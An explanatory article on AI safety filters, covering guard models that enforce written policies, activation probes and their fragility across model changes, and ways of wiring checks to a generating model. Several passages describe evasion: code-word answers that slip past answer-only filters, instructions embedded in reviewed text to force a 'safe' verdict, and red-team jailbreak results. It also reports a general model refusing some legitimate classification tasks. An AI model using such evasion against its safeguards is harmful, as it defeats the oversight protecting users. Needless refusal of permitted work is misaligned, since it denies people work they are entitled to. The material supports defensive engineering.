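# Safety filters across model families: separate policy-enforcement models and checks on internal representations

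## What a safety filter reads, and what ties it to one model

A safety filter inspects a language model's inputs, outputs, or internal computations and flags material that breaks a set of rules. A flag may block the prompt, cut off the answer, or send the exchange to a slower and more careful check. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. They add filters because current training does not make those refusals robust enough, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

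Filters that read text usually use a second language model, the *enforcement model*, placed before or after the *generating model* that writes the answer. The enforcement model compares the text with a *policy*, the written rules on what users and the model may do and in which context. Many papers call it a guard model; Llama Guard, WildGuard and ShieldGemma are well-known examples. An *internal check* reads the generating model's intermediate numbers instead of text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the AI developer Anthropic that combines the two.

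Suppose a team runs an assistant on a model from Meta's Llama line, has a filter that works, and now wants to switch to a model from Alibaba's Qwen line. Llama and Qwen are different *model families*. A model family is one developer's line of models with a shared design, tokenizer and training recipe. The team can keep its policy document. What else it can keep depends on what the filter takes as input, so it helps to follow a prompt through a model first.

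### From text to activations and back

Nearly every large language model is a transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the standard architecture for building such models. A *tokenizer* first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a vector for each token, a list of numbers whose length is the model's *hidden width*, and adds information about the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. According to the university course notes *Transformers*, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a hidden width of 12,288 and 96 layers.

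An internal check depends most on what happens inside the stack of layers. Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) introduced the picture most researchers now use, in which each token has a *residual stream*, a vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Within a layer, attention moves information from one token's stream to another's, and the feedforward network works on each token separately. An *activation* is the vector the model computes for one token at one layer. If we count one per token at each layer, GPT-3 computes 9,600 activations, or about 118 million numbers, for a 100-token prompt before it starts its answer.

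Before a user's message reaches a chat model, software wraps it in a *chat format*, which consists of markers that show who is speaking and, in many releases, a default system text that the user never sees. The markers and system text become tokens with their own activations, and through attention they affect the activations of later tokens.

### Where a filter can read

A text filter can read the prompt alone, the answer alone, or both together. The choice matters because attackers can ask a model to answer in code words. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of answers that refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings". Such an answer looks harmless on its own, but much less so alongside the prompt that set up the code. A filter on the answer can also run on each new batch of tokens while the generating model is still writing.

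An enforcement model is a transformer with its own tokenizer, layers and chat format. It may be a model fine-tuned (trained further) for this one job, or a general model with a detection prompt. Either way, its input is text, which it processes the same way whichever system produced it.

An internal check is usually a *probe*, a small classifier that a team trains on activations. Kramár and colleagues take one activation per token at a fixed layer near the middle of the model. In the simplest version the probe multiplies each coordinate of the activation *h* by a learned weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

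score = *w* · *h* + *b*

A sigmoid function can then convert the score to a number between 0 and 1. The number of weights in *w* equals the model's hidden width. Geometrically, *w* is a direction in activation space, and the score increases as an activation lies further along it.

To train a probe, a team runs labelled examples through the generating model, saves the activations, and fits *w* and *b* without changing the model. The team must also choose which layer and tokens the probe reads. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used cross-validation to choose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) covers 64 candidate places, taking the input to each of 32 layers at both the last token of the user's content and the last token of the whole formatted prompt. Other designs average over all tokens or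 take the highest-scoring one. All these choices are specific to the model on which the team made them.

A probe that works well shows that a simple linear rule can extract the information from the activations. Bau Lab's *Tutorial* cautions that this does not show that the generating model uses the information to produce its output. This may not matter much for a filter, which only has to detect the information, but it means that the signal the probe relies on can change while the model's behaviour stays the same.

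### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most filters give each item a score and act when the score reaches a *threshold*. (A prompted model that replies only yes or no gives no score, and so leaves nothing to adjust. McKenzie and colleagues get round this by comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to two continuations, one for each verdict.) Once the threshold is in place, two rates describe the filter:

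- The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless items that the filter flags.
- *Recall*, or the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful items that it flags.

A lower threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate, so a recall figure means little without the matching false-positive rate. Papers in this field usually report recall at a false-positive rate of 1% or 5%. A filter's *operating point* is its recall and false-positive rate at the threshold in use.

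Even a 1% false-positive rate produces many mistaken flags at scale. If a service receives a million prompts a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, a filter with 70% recall and a 1% false-positive rate catches 700 harmful prompts but also flags 9,990 harmless ones, so about 93% of its flags are mistakes.

To set the threshold, a team scores a set of harmless prompts and picks the level that only a permitted share of them reaches. Part of *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) does this with 1,000 harmless prompts. If the permitted share is 1%, the threshold sits near the tenth-highest score, so a handful of unusual prompts largely determine its value.

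*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the filter scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one. A perfect filter reaches 100% (also written as 1.0), and guessing gives 50%. AUROC is useful for comparing filters because it doesn't require choosing a threshold. But it averages over all possible thresholds, including many that no service could tolerate, so a high AUROC can hide poor recall when few false positives are allowed. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports a deployed classifier with an AUROC of 0.94 that catches only 30% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate.

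AUROC has a second limitation, which matters when the model changes. Shire and Kim point out that if a new model raises every score by the same amount, the order of the scores stays the same and so does AUROC. But the threshold hasn't changed, so harmless prompts that used to score just below it now score above it. Suppose harmless scores are normally distributed and 1% of them exceed the threshold. Raising every score by one standard deviation increases the false-positive rate to about 9%.

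### What each filter depends on

The table sets the common filter types against the things that a change of generating model can alter.

| Dependency | Enforcement model on the prompt | Enforcement model on the answer | Probe on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the generating model's weights | No | No | Yes, or a provider that exposes the activations |
| Hidden width | No | No | Yes: one probe weight per coordinate |
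| Number of layers | No | No | Yes: the probe belongs to a particular layer |
| Orientation of the internal coordinates | No | No | Yes |
| Generating model's tokenizer | No: it has its own | No: it has its own | Yes: different tokens give different activations |
| Generating model's chat format | Only in the software that extracts the text | Only in the software that extracts the text | Yes: markers and system text alter the activations |
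| Style of the generating model's output | No | Yes | Only if the probe reads answer tokens |
| Policy text | Yes | Yes | Through the labels on its training examples |

Two models with the same width and depth can still differ in orientation, meaning the directions in which their residual streams represent information. Rotating every vector in a trained transformer's residual stream by the same rotation *R*, and adjusting each matrix that reads from or writes to the stream to compensate, leaves the model's answers unchanged, apart from details of normalisation. But a probe from the original model now fails, because it computes *w* · *Rh* instead of *w* · *h*. It would need the weights *Rw* to give the old score. Training optimises a model's output, which does not determine the orientation. Two separately trained models may therefore hold the same information in different directions, and a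 single rotation is not guaranteed to align them.

Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* finds that some individual coordinates have special significance in practice, although theory predicts that none should. It provisionally attributes this to Adam, a widely used training algorithm. This is little help in moving a probe from one model to another, because a coordinate can stand out in both models without meaning the same thing in each.

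The column entries for text filters are mostly "No", and the main argument for these filters is that they are easier to reuse across models, though they have no access to internal states. An answer filter fitted to one model's short, plain replies may still behave differently on a model that writes long replies full of headings and caveats. A filter's policy can also change between releases. Shire and Kim leave successive releases of Llama Guard out of their main comparison because the list of hazard categories changed along with the model, so a difference in flags could reflect new rules as easily as a new representation.

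### Three kinds of change

The mildest change is an *update to the same model*. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, defines an update as a change to the weights or their numerical precision that keeps the architecture and the tokenizer interface, so that layer 12 before the update corresponds to layer 12 after it. Quantization, which stores the weights in fewer bits to save memory, is an update, and so is fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. *Successors* of a base model, such as a chat version or a version trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model, also count if they keep the architecture.

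Public releases don't fit that definition neatly. Shire and Kim count the released configuration as part of the update, and in some of their comparisons the released chat format too. Between Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta extended the maximum input from 8,192 to 131,072 positions, changed how the model encodes position, and added a default system block. Mistral's 7B instruction model got a new tokenizer between versions 0.2 and 0.3, which increased the vocabulary from 32,000 to 32,768. In both cases the hidden width is the same, so the old probe still runs on the new activations and returns scores, with no error message if those scores have drifted.

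A *move within a family* is a switch to another size or generation of model from the same developer. The training recipe and tokenizer may be much the same, but the width and number of layers usually differ. Qwen2.5-3B has a hidden width of 2,048, so a probe built for it has 2,048 weights and can't be applied to a wider model in the family, a failure that is at least obvious. Version numbers are a poor guide to which kind of change a team is facing. Moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 at 8B kept the hidden width the same, while moving from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, two generations of Google's open models, changed it.

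In a *move to another family*, everything in the table except the policy can change at once. Some dimensions may still match by coincidence. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same number of layers and the same width of 4,096, so a probe from one will run on the other without an error, but matching sizes don't show that the coordinates have the same meaning. According to *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026), a team whose probe exists only in the old model's coordinates may have to collect labelled activations again, select a layer again, then fit and validate another probe. The team can reuse its labelled prompts, but labels on answers are harder to carry over because the new model will write different answers, which someone has to judge.

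## Building a separate model that enforces a written policy

A team that filters text can write its policy before it has chosen either model. Suppose a company runs a homework assistant for teenagers and writes three rules:

1. Answers must not encourage anyone to try a dangerous stunt or challenge.
2. Answers must not give instructions for medical or cosmetic procedures at home, including ear piercing.
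3. Answers may explain why an activity is dangerous if they leave out steps that a reader could copy.

A user asks how to pierce an ear at home. The assistant tells them to sterilise a needle, mark the earlobe and push the needle through. The answer breaks rule 2, which prohibits instructions for medical procedures at home, so the filter should flag it. The company then opens a second service for adults training as piercers. Its only change to the policy is to add an exception to rule 2 for ear-piercing advice that covers hygiene. The correct verdict on the same exchange is now "no violation", even though the enforcement model's weights have not changed.

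OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, prepared with the open-source safety group ROOST, recommends that a policy have four parts: instructions to the model, definitions of key terms, criteria for what does and doesn't violate the policy, and short examples of borderline cases. The examples settle cases that the definitions leave open. In a sample policy on dangerous challenges, "Where can I buy Benadryl?" is acceptable, but the same question with "to try the challenge" at the end is a violation. The guide advises against words like "generally" and "usually", and asks policy authors to state which rule takes precedence when two conflict. It suggests 400 to 600 tokens per policy, although gpt-oss-safeguard can give reasonable output with about 10,000.

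### Categories trained into the weights

Whether a filter follows the edit to rule 2 depends on where its builders put the rules. In the older design, the rules are in the model's weights. For Llama Guard (2023), Meta fine-tuned a language model to sort prompts and answers into a fixed list of hazard categories. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) credits Llama Guard with establishing this approach. Later models of this type include Google's ShieldGemma, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and Meta's Llama Guard 4, which is built on Llama 4 Scout and also accepts images.

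OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains how such classifiers learn. Developers label thousands of examples under a policy, and the classifier infers the boundary from what the flagged examples have in common, without being given the policy itself. To apply the new rule 2, the company would have to relabel its piercing examples, probably collect more, and retrain. Fortune (2025) describes that process as slow and potentially expensive. But the resulting classifier is fast and inexpensive to run, and it can be very accurate on the harms it was built for.

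The line between guards with fixed categories and guards that take a written policy is less clear than vendors' descriptions suggest. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) lists Llama Guard 4 as a model that users can prompt with new categories and IBM's Granite Guardian as one that takes a policy in its prompt. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) puts both product lines among the guards with fixed categories. A team is better off testing whether a model can apply a new rule without retraining than relying on either paper's classification.

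*AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) ran this kind of test on Qwen3Guard. Each of its 1,000 test items pairs a policy with a record of what a user or an AI agent did, and policies across the dataset contain between 1 and 100 rules. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard caught 27% of the violations and the 8-billion version caught 26%. On DynaBench, an older test whose rules include "Never use emojis", both caught about 2%. That result is weak evidence of how well Qwen3Guard does its intended job, since no list of hazards covers emojis. But the larger model did no better than the smaller one on either test, so a team with unusual rules can't expect a bigger classifier of the same kind to solve the problem.

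### gpt-oss-safeguard

The newer design puts the policy in the enforcement model's input, alongside the text it classifies. In October 2025 OpenAI released two such models with downloadable weights, both fine-tuned from its general-purpose gpt-oss models. OpenAI says the larger has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active (used for any one token), and the smaller has 21 billion, of which 3.6 billion are active. The larger fits on a single H100, a data-centre graphics processor.

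OpenAI warns that both models work correctly only with its *harmony* format. The policy goes in the system message, and the content to classify goes in the user message. The model writes its reasoning in one channel, then its verdict in another. Common serving software applies the format automatically, and the generating model can keep its own format.

OpenAI developed the method on an internal model called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares Safety Reasoner, the two released models and several general-purpose models on three tests. F1 combines recall with *precision*, the share of flags that are correct.

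| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | F1 on OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

To measure *multi-policy accuracy*, OpenAI gives the model several policies at once and counts an item as correct only if the verdict is right under every policy. This is strict, since a model that is right 90% of the time on each policy, with independent errors, would score about 48% on seven policies. OpenAI doesn't report how many policies it used, so readers can't convert the 46.3% into an error rate for a single policy.

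Comparisons within the table are more useful. Fine-tuning added 11 to 14 points of multi-policy accuracy over the original gpt-oss models, but only about 2 to 4 points of F1 on the other two tests. The larger safeguard model has more than five times the parameters of the smaller one, but scores less than 3 points higher on multi-policy accuracy and no higher on the other tests. Based on these figures, the smaller model seems the sensible one to try first. However, all the figures come from OpenAI, and the multi-policy results depend on its internal policies and labels.

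OpenAI describes two limits of gpt-oss-safeguard. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled samples can still outperform it, and OpenAI suggests that a dedicated classifier may be worth the effort for more complex risks. The reasoning also takes time and computing power. In some recent launches, OpenAI used up to 16% of its total compute for safety reasoning. It sends most traffic through small, fast classifiers first, and in some cases shows users the output while Safety Reasoner runs in the background.

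### CoPE, and where the labels come from

CoPE (Content Policy Evaluator), from the company Zentropi, also reads the policy at run time but doesn't write out its reasoning. Its first open version, CoPE-A-9B, is Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 with a small LoRA add-on. It takes a policy and a piece of text and outputs a single token, 0 or 1. Chakrabarti and colleagues report that it responds in under 200 milliseconds on an A100, an older data-centre processor.

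A model can learn to ignore the policy in its input if the training labels always agree with common sense. Chakrabarti and colleagues avoid this with "contradictory example training". They wrote five versions of a policy for each of seven harm areas, from very permissive to very strict. In some areas they also varied each version, for instance by removing one group from the list of protected groups, which gave roughly 15 to 25 policies per area. The same text therefore appears in the training data with opposite labels, and the model can get both right only if it uses the policy.

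Such training needs a great many labels. The CoPE team got most of them from SafetyKit, a moderation tool that runs on GPT-4, and used people mainly to settle disagreements. Their procedure, *binocular labeling*, also shows how a team can find the vague parts of its own policy:

1. Write the policy, and have a language model reword it without changing the meaning.
2. Label the same texts under both wordings.
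3. Review by hand only the texts on which the two sets of labels differ.
4. Clarify the passages that caused the differences, and repeat until the two sets agree with an F1 above 90%.

In the piercing example, an answer that mentions only clean hands might get different verdicts under the two wordings. The policy's writers would then have to decide what "covers hygiene" requires. Even a team that trains nothing needs such labels to measure how well its filter works. A model can also generate training examples from a written constitution, as Anthropic does for its classifiers.

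On hate speech, CoPE-A-9B reached an F1 of 91% on a test by its maker, Zentropi, compared with 87% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, 80% for ShieldGemma and 74% for Llama Guard 3. On Ethos, a public hate-speech dataset, the same four models scored 84%, 84%, 82% and 83%, respectively. CoPE's wide lead appears only on policies that Zentropi wrote and labels that it produced. That lead shows the value of following a particular definition of hate speech, but a team with a conventional definition would gain almost no accuracy over Llama Guard 3. CoPE scored lowest on harassment, at 73%, and Zentropi tested it only in US English.

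Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) announces a newer model that checks a text against many policies in one pass. The accompanying software processes a fixed set of policies once and reuses the result for every text, which saves computation when the policies are longer than the texts. Zentropi reports that the model scored 0.766 for following supplied policies on a benchmark the company built, up from 0.634 for its previous text model.

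### Output format and hostile text

The rest of the system has to parse the enforcement model's answer, so the policy prompt should specify its exact format. OpenAI's guide offers three options: a bare 0 or 1, a verdict with the identifier of the broken rule, or a verdict with the identifier and a short rationale. For the homework assistant, the second option would return "violation: 1, rule: 2". A moderator can quickly check that against the policy, and the team can see which rules cause the most mistaken flags. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a software wrapper that adds its own instruction to make each reply end in VIOLATION or SAFE.

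When a model answers with only a digit, it is easy to compute an adjustable score from the probabilities of the two verdicts, as McKenzie and colleagues do. This is harder with a model that reasons first, because its reasoning has usually determined the verdict before it gives one.

The rationale that gpt-oss-safeguard gives for a decision is weak evidence of how it reached that decision. OpenAI's guide promotes the model for explaining its decisions, but the technical report warns that its reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy in the prompt. The rationale can still point a developer to a badly worded rule.

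The output format also can't prevent an attack in which someone writes an instruction to return 0 into the text under review. Feng and colleagues put the policy in the system message and the record in a marked-off area that their model should treat only as evidence. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard to follow the system message over the user message. But in a test of whether a user message can make the model write "access granted" when the system message forbids it, the fine-tuned models did worse than the originals. The large one passed 73% of cases, down from 78%, and the small one passed 51%, down from 64%. OpenAI ran this test in ordinary chat, a use it doesn't recommend for these models, so the rates for classification may differ. A team should include text with embedded instructions in its own test set.

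### Testing the policy and the model together

Policy-enforcement models tend to outscore their rivals on tests built by their own developers. Feng and colleagues trained AdaGuard, starting from Qwen3Guard's weights, to read user-written policies. The 4-billion-parameter model reaches 89% accuracy on their dataset, compared with 64% for the 8-billion-parameter version of DynaGuard, an earlier policy-reading model. On DynaBench, which DynaGuard's developers built, DynaGuard leads by 80% to 72%.

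Zhang and colleagues, at ByteDance and the University of Melbourne, tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. They had language models write 1,000 conversations and three policies for each. The easiest policy has 16 rules on average, each independent of the others. The second adds exceptions, which can excuse a violation, and conditions, which can make a rule stricter. The third keeps this structure but uses invented concepts, so that a model can't rely on what it already knows about safety. A typical case breaks about six rules, and an answer counts as correct only if it names exactly those. The researchers asked for the whole list at once and, in a second setting, about one rule at a time.

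| Type of policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | GPT-5.5, whole policy | GPT-5.5, one rule at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 38.6% | 46.5% | 54.0% | 47.8% |
| Exceptions and conditions | 2.0% | 42.3% | 35.3% | 51.5% |
| Invented concepts | 0.2% | 8.0% | 12.9% | 12.1% |

The 38.6% in the first row is less alarming than it looks, because it corresponds to about 94% accuracy on each of the 16 rules if errors are independent, and a filter that only has to block or pass an answer doesn't need the full list of broken rules. The fall to 2% is more serious. Of all the rules that either the model or the answer key listed as broken, 18% appeared in only one of the two lists in the first set, and 52% in the second.

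Most of that loss disappears when the model judges one rule at a time, so gpt-oss-safeguard seems to handle exceptions well when it doesn't have to find them. In that setting, the researchers had already gathered the relevant context for each rule. A team would have to do this itself by writing each rule together with its exceptions. Judging rules separately also takes one call per rule, or nearly 29 calls per conversation for the second set. According to OpenAI's guide, adding policies to one prompt also causes small but meaningful losses in accuracy.

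GPT-5.5, a general-purpose OpenAI model, handled long policies far better, but it refused to answer in 7.9% of cases, compared with 0.5% for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b. The published scores exclude refusals, but a team that uses a general model as a live filter needs a rule for handling them. One weakness of the test is that models wrote the conversations and supplied the labels, although human experts agreed with more than 90% of the labels they checked.

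A model can be highly accurate without following the policy, because it may flag an answer that looks harmful and be right by coincidence. The edit to rule 2 tests for this, and Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a larger scale. They took items that broke a rule, deleted only that rule from the policy, and checked whether the verdict changed to safe. The general model Qwen3-4B changed its verdict in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, which its developers had trained specifically to enforce policies, did so in 36%. Qwen3-4B was still a poor filter, with an F1 of 27% under the full policy, compared with 57% for DynaGuard-8B.

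Li and colleagues also shuffled the order of the rules, which should make no difference, but DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 74%. They use both results to argue for their own model, LPG, which saves time by replacing most of the written reasoning with a few internal vectors. They did not try the two experiments on gpt-oss-safeguard or CoPE, but anyone with a labelled test set and a text editor can repeat them. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) applies the same idea to images and includes a score for cases where the image stays the same but a change of policy should reverse the decision.

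In *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, Willner (2026) describes using Zentropi's tools to build a first draft of such a filter in about an hour, to catch requests to undress real people in photographs. Willner, who co-founded Zentropi, says the filter works well on the examples he used, but he has not tried it on a second dataset and expects somewhat lower accuracy there. He says good test data remain hard to find because most public benchmarks are published without the guidelines their labellers followed.

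### The policy as a portable part

Because the policy is ordinary text, a team can move it to another enforcement model, and other organisations can adopt it. In March 2026 OpenAI released teen-safety policies, written as prompts, that cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous activities, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) says the policies can be used directly with gpt-oss-safeguard and other reasoning models, and encourages developers to translate and extend them. The announcement gives no accuracy figures for any model.

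A team moving a policy to CoPE-A-9B will probably have to adapt it. The policy on dangerous activities has four labels, one for acceptable material and one each for promotion, instruction and at-home procedures. CoPE-A-9B outputs only 0 or 1, so the team would have to merge the last three labels or query the model separately for each. The basic structure should carry over more easily, since CoPE's training policies also consist of a definition, inclusions, exclusions and borderline examples. After the move, the team has to rerun its tests, because two models can apply the same wording differently. The policy text does not determine how accurately the classifier will label answers from a new generating model.

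If much of the industry reuses one company's safety models and policies, that company's view of safety spreads with them. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, objected to OpenAI's release on the ground that safety standards reflect the values of whoever writes them. The teen-safety policies, for example, prohibit at-home ear piercing, which another organisation might reasonably allow with hygiene advice. OpenAI calls the policies a starting point and lets developers change or replace them, as the homework company did when it rewrote rule 2.

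That reply holds for the written rules but is weaker for the model, because training also shapes the model's verdicts. Willner observes that even the most advanced general models tend to classify content in line with their own safety training, and in Li and colleagues' experiment, DynaGuard-8B usually kept its verdict after the rule behind it was deleted. A model given a different policy may therefore still enforce the one it was trained on. Users can check for this by deleting a rule and seeing whether the verdict changes.

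## Connecting the enforcement model to the generating model

Once the homework company has a policy and an enforcement model, it has to decide when to run the check. For the user who asked how to pierce an ear at home, it can check the question, the answer while the assistant is still writing it, or the finished answer. The choice determines how much text the enforcement model sees, how long the user waits, and what the company can still do about a violation.

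### Checking the prompt

A service can check prompts without delaying its responses. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a setup that sends the prompt to the assistant and the enforcement model at the same time and can interrupt the conversation if the enforcement model flags the prompt. The user waits for the check only if it takes longer than the assistant takes to produce its first words. Running the check first adds its full duration to every request, but avoids using compute to answer prompts that the service blocks.

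The main weakness of filtering prompts is that a prompt doesn't determine its answer. All three of the company's rules apply to answers, and rule 3 allows the assistant to explain why home piercing is dangerous. If the filter blocks the question, the user never gets that explanation, but if it lets the question through, nothing enforces rule 2. Zhao and colleagues found that safety test sets differ more on prompts than on answers. They suspect that some test authors accept borderline prompts and trust the model to answer safely, while others want to block those prompts. A user can also disguise a harmful request so that it becomes recognisable only when the generating model starts to answer.

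Many assistants search a document collection and add what they find to the user's question, and this added text can also affect the filter's verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) reports that harmless Wikipedia articles made prompt filters more likely to return a "safe" verdict, which reduced false positives on harmless questions but also made the filters miss some harmful ones. A team can check the user's message without the documents, but it then needs a separate check for harmful content in the documents.

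The usual response to a flagged prompt is a fixed refusal. *Carolina Guide* (2026) describes an academic policy assistant that issues such refusals before it searches any documents. Because a legitimate question can contain a prohibited term, the assistant also looks for related material it may discuss. If it finds some, it offers the user reworded questions to click on.

### Checking the finished answer

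A check on the finished answer can apply the company's rules directly, but the user may have to wait for the whole answer. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with answers averaging 160 tokens and an enforcement model that took 36 milliseconds to check each one. The check adds little to the time needed to complete an answer, but chat services normally display text as the model writes it. At 40 tokens a second, a 160-token answer takes four seconds to write, and a service that withholds it until the check is done shows the user nothing during that time. If the service displays the text immediately, the user may read a violation before the filter removes it.

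A check on the answer alone can also miss content that makes sense only alongside the question. Many enforcement models accept both the question and the answer, but the connecting software has to supply them correctly. Mozilla.ai's wrapper for gpt-oss-safeguard takes a single piece of text and has no separate field for the answer. According to its documentation page, *gpt-oss-safeguard*, developers must include any conversation context in that text.

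The wrapper for WildGuard has a field for the answer, and Mozilla.ai's page *WildGuard* lists three signals: whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is a refusal, and whether the answer is harmful. The overall verdict is negative if either the request or the answer is harmful, so a team that blocks answers on this verdict would block even a refusal to a harmful request. To judge the answer, the team should use the third signal.

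A service that has the complete answer can respond to a flag in several ways. The *Carolina Guide* assistant corrects minor violations automatically and rejects answers with major ones. A service can also send the answer to a slower enforcement model or to a person.

### Checking the answer as the model writes it

An enforcement model can also check an answer one sentence at a time. The software holds new text in a short buffer and displays each sentence only after the enforcement model has passed it. In Yu and colleagues' simulation, 16 checks per answer add 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds if the generating model pauses for each check. If the generating model writes the next sentence during the check, only the last check adds any delay, and the total is 36 milliseconds. At 40 tokens a second, the user sees the first ten-token sentence after about 0.3 seconds, instead of waiting four seconds for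 the full answer.

This works only if the enforcement model keeps up with the generating model. At 160 tokens a second, ten tokens take 62.5 milliseconds, which is enough time for a 36-millisecond check. At 320 tokens a second, ten tokens take 31.25 milliseconds, so the checks fall slightly behind and the total delay rises to 102.5 milliseconds. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) reports generation times of 9.8 milliseconds per token for Llama3-8B-Instruct and 99.2 for the 70B version. A 36-millisecond check could therefore run on every token from the larger model, but not from the smaller one. A team that switches to a faster generating model may have to check less often or display text more slowly, even if the enforcement model is equally accurate.

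Incomplete text is also harder to judge. When Yu and colleagues trained their enforcement model only on complete answers, it caught 61% of the unsafe answers in one test set within the first two sentences. Adding partial answers to the training data raised this to 89%. Such training needs labels that show where an answer becomes unsafe, which few datasets have. Zhao and colleagues generate these labels automatically by cutting an answer off after each token and having several models continue it. They mark a token as the start of the unsafe part if at least 85% of the continuations are unsafe or borderline and a large model also judges the text so far to be unsafe.

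Frequent checks make false positives more likely, because one mistaken flag is enough to stop a harmless answer. Yu and colleagues count an error if the filter flags a harmless answer at any point. Their model flagged an average of 7.4% of harmless answers across five test sets. On their own test set, which includes the generating model's reasoning, WildGuard flagged 45% and Llama Guard 3 flagged 59%. Even 7.4% would be far too high for a live service that blocks on every flag, though safety test sets contain more borderline material than ordinary traffic does. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard, which reads one token at a time, reduces isolated mistakes by requiring two consecutive flagged tokens. It scores about two points lower than the version that reads complete answers.

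Repeated reading also takes more computing power. If an enforcement model rereads the whole answer after every 32 tokens, it processes 6,720 answer tokens in total for a 640-token answer. A model that stores its earlier computations, as the streaming Qwen3Guard does, processes each token once. But stopping unsafe answers at the first flag avoids generating the rest, which saved Yu and colleagues between 64 and 451 tokens per answer, depending on the test set.

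### Anthropic's comparison of separate and joint checks

Cunningham and colleagues tested whether a filter works better when it reads the answer together with the prompt. Anthropic's older system had one classifier for prompts and a smaller one that read only the answer, as the model wrote it. The new *exchange classifier* first checks the prompt, then rereads it with each batch of new answer tokens. The researchers used their prompt classifier on the whole exchange without special training. They set both systems to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats with language models.

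Anthropic then invited outside testers (a red team) to find attacks that would make the protected model answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A *high-risk vulnerability* is an attack that gets answers to more than five of the questions, where an automated score rates each answer as at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The table also includes a two-stage version of the exchange classifier.

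| System | Relative computing cost | Vulnerabilities found | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Refusals in production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |

The exchange classifier had less than half the vulnerability rate of the older system and refused about half as much production traffic, but used 50% more compute. Cunningham and colleagues had expected fewer vulnerabilities, because context makes disguised content easier to recognise. Disguising content can also make the model's answers less accurate, which hinders the attacker. Two attacks of this kind reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%. The gap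 between the two results suggests that better attacks could preserve more of the model's ability.

The vulnerability counts are too small to settle the comparison. At the older system's rate, 226,000 queries would produce about four vulnerabilities, and a result of two or fewer would occur by chance about 20% of the time if discoveries were independent. The time testers needed, like the vulnerability rates, suggests that the exchange classifier is harder to break. Testers reported taking an average of 27 hours to find each of the four attacks that got the older system to answer all eight questions, while the only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

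The two systems also protected different Claude models, but the researchers don't expect this to matter much because earlier work found that the classifier largely determines robustness. More seriously, the exchange classifier uses a larger model to check answers than the older system did. Some of the improvement may come from the larger model, and the experiment can't separate this from the effect of context.

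### A cheap check before an expensive one

The third row of the table is a *cascade*. A small exchange classifier reads all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one, which decides whether to block them. The small classifier can flag far more harmless traffic than a filter that blocks users directly, because its flags only trigger another check. Anthropic set the small classifier's threshold to catch the vast majority of attacks in internal red-team data, and about 10% of traffic went on to the larger classifier. The system refused 0.036% of all traffic, so the larger classifier blocked about one in 280 of the exchanges it received.

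The small classifier costs about a third as much to run as the larger one. If running the larger classifier on all traffic costs 1, the cascade costs

0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

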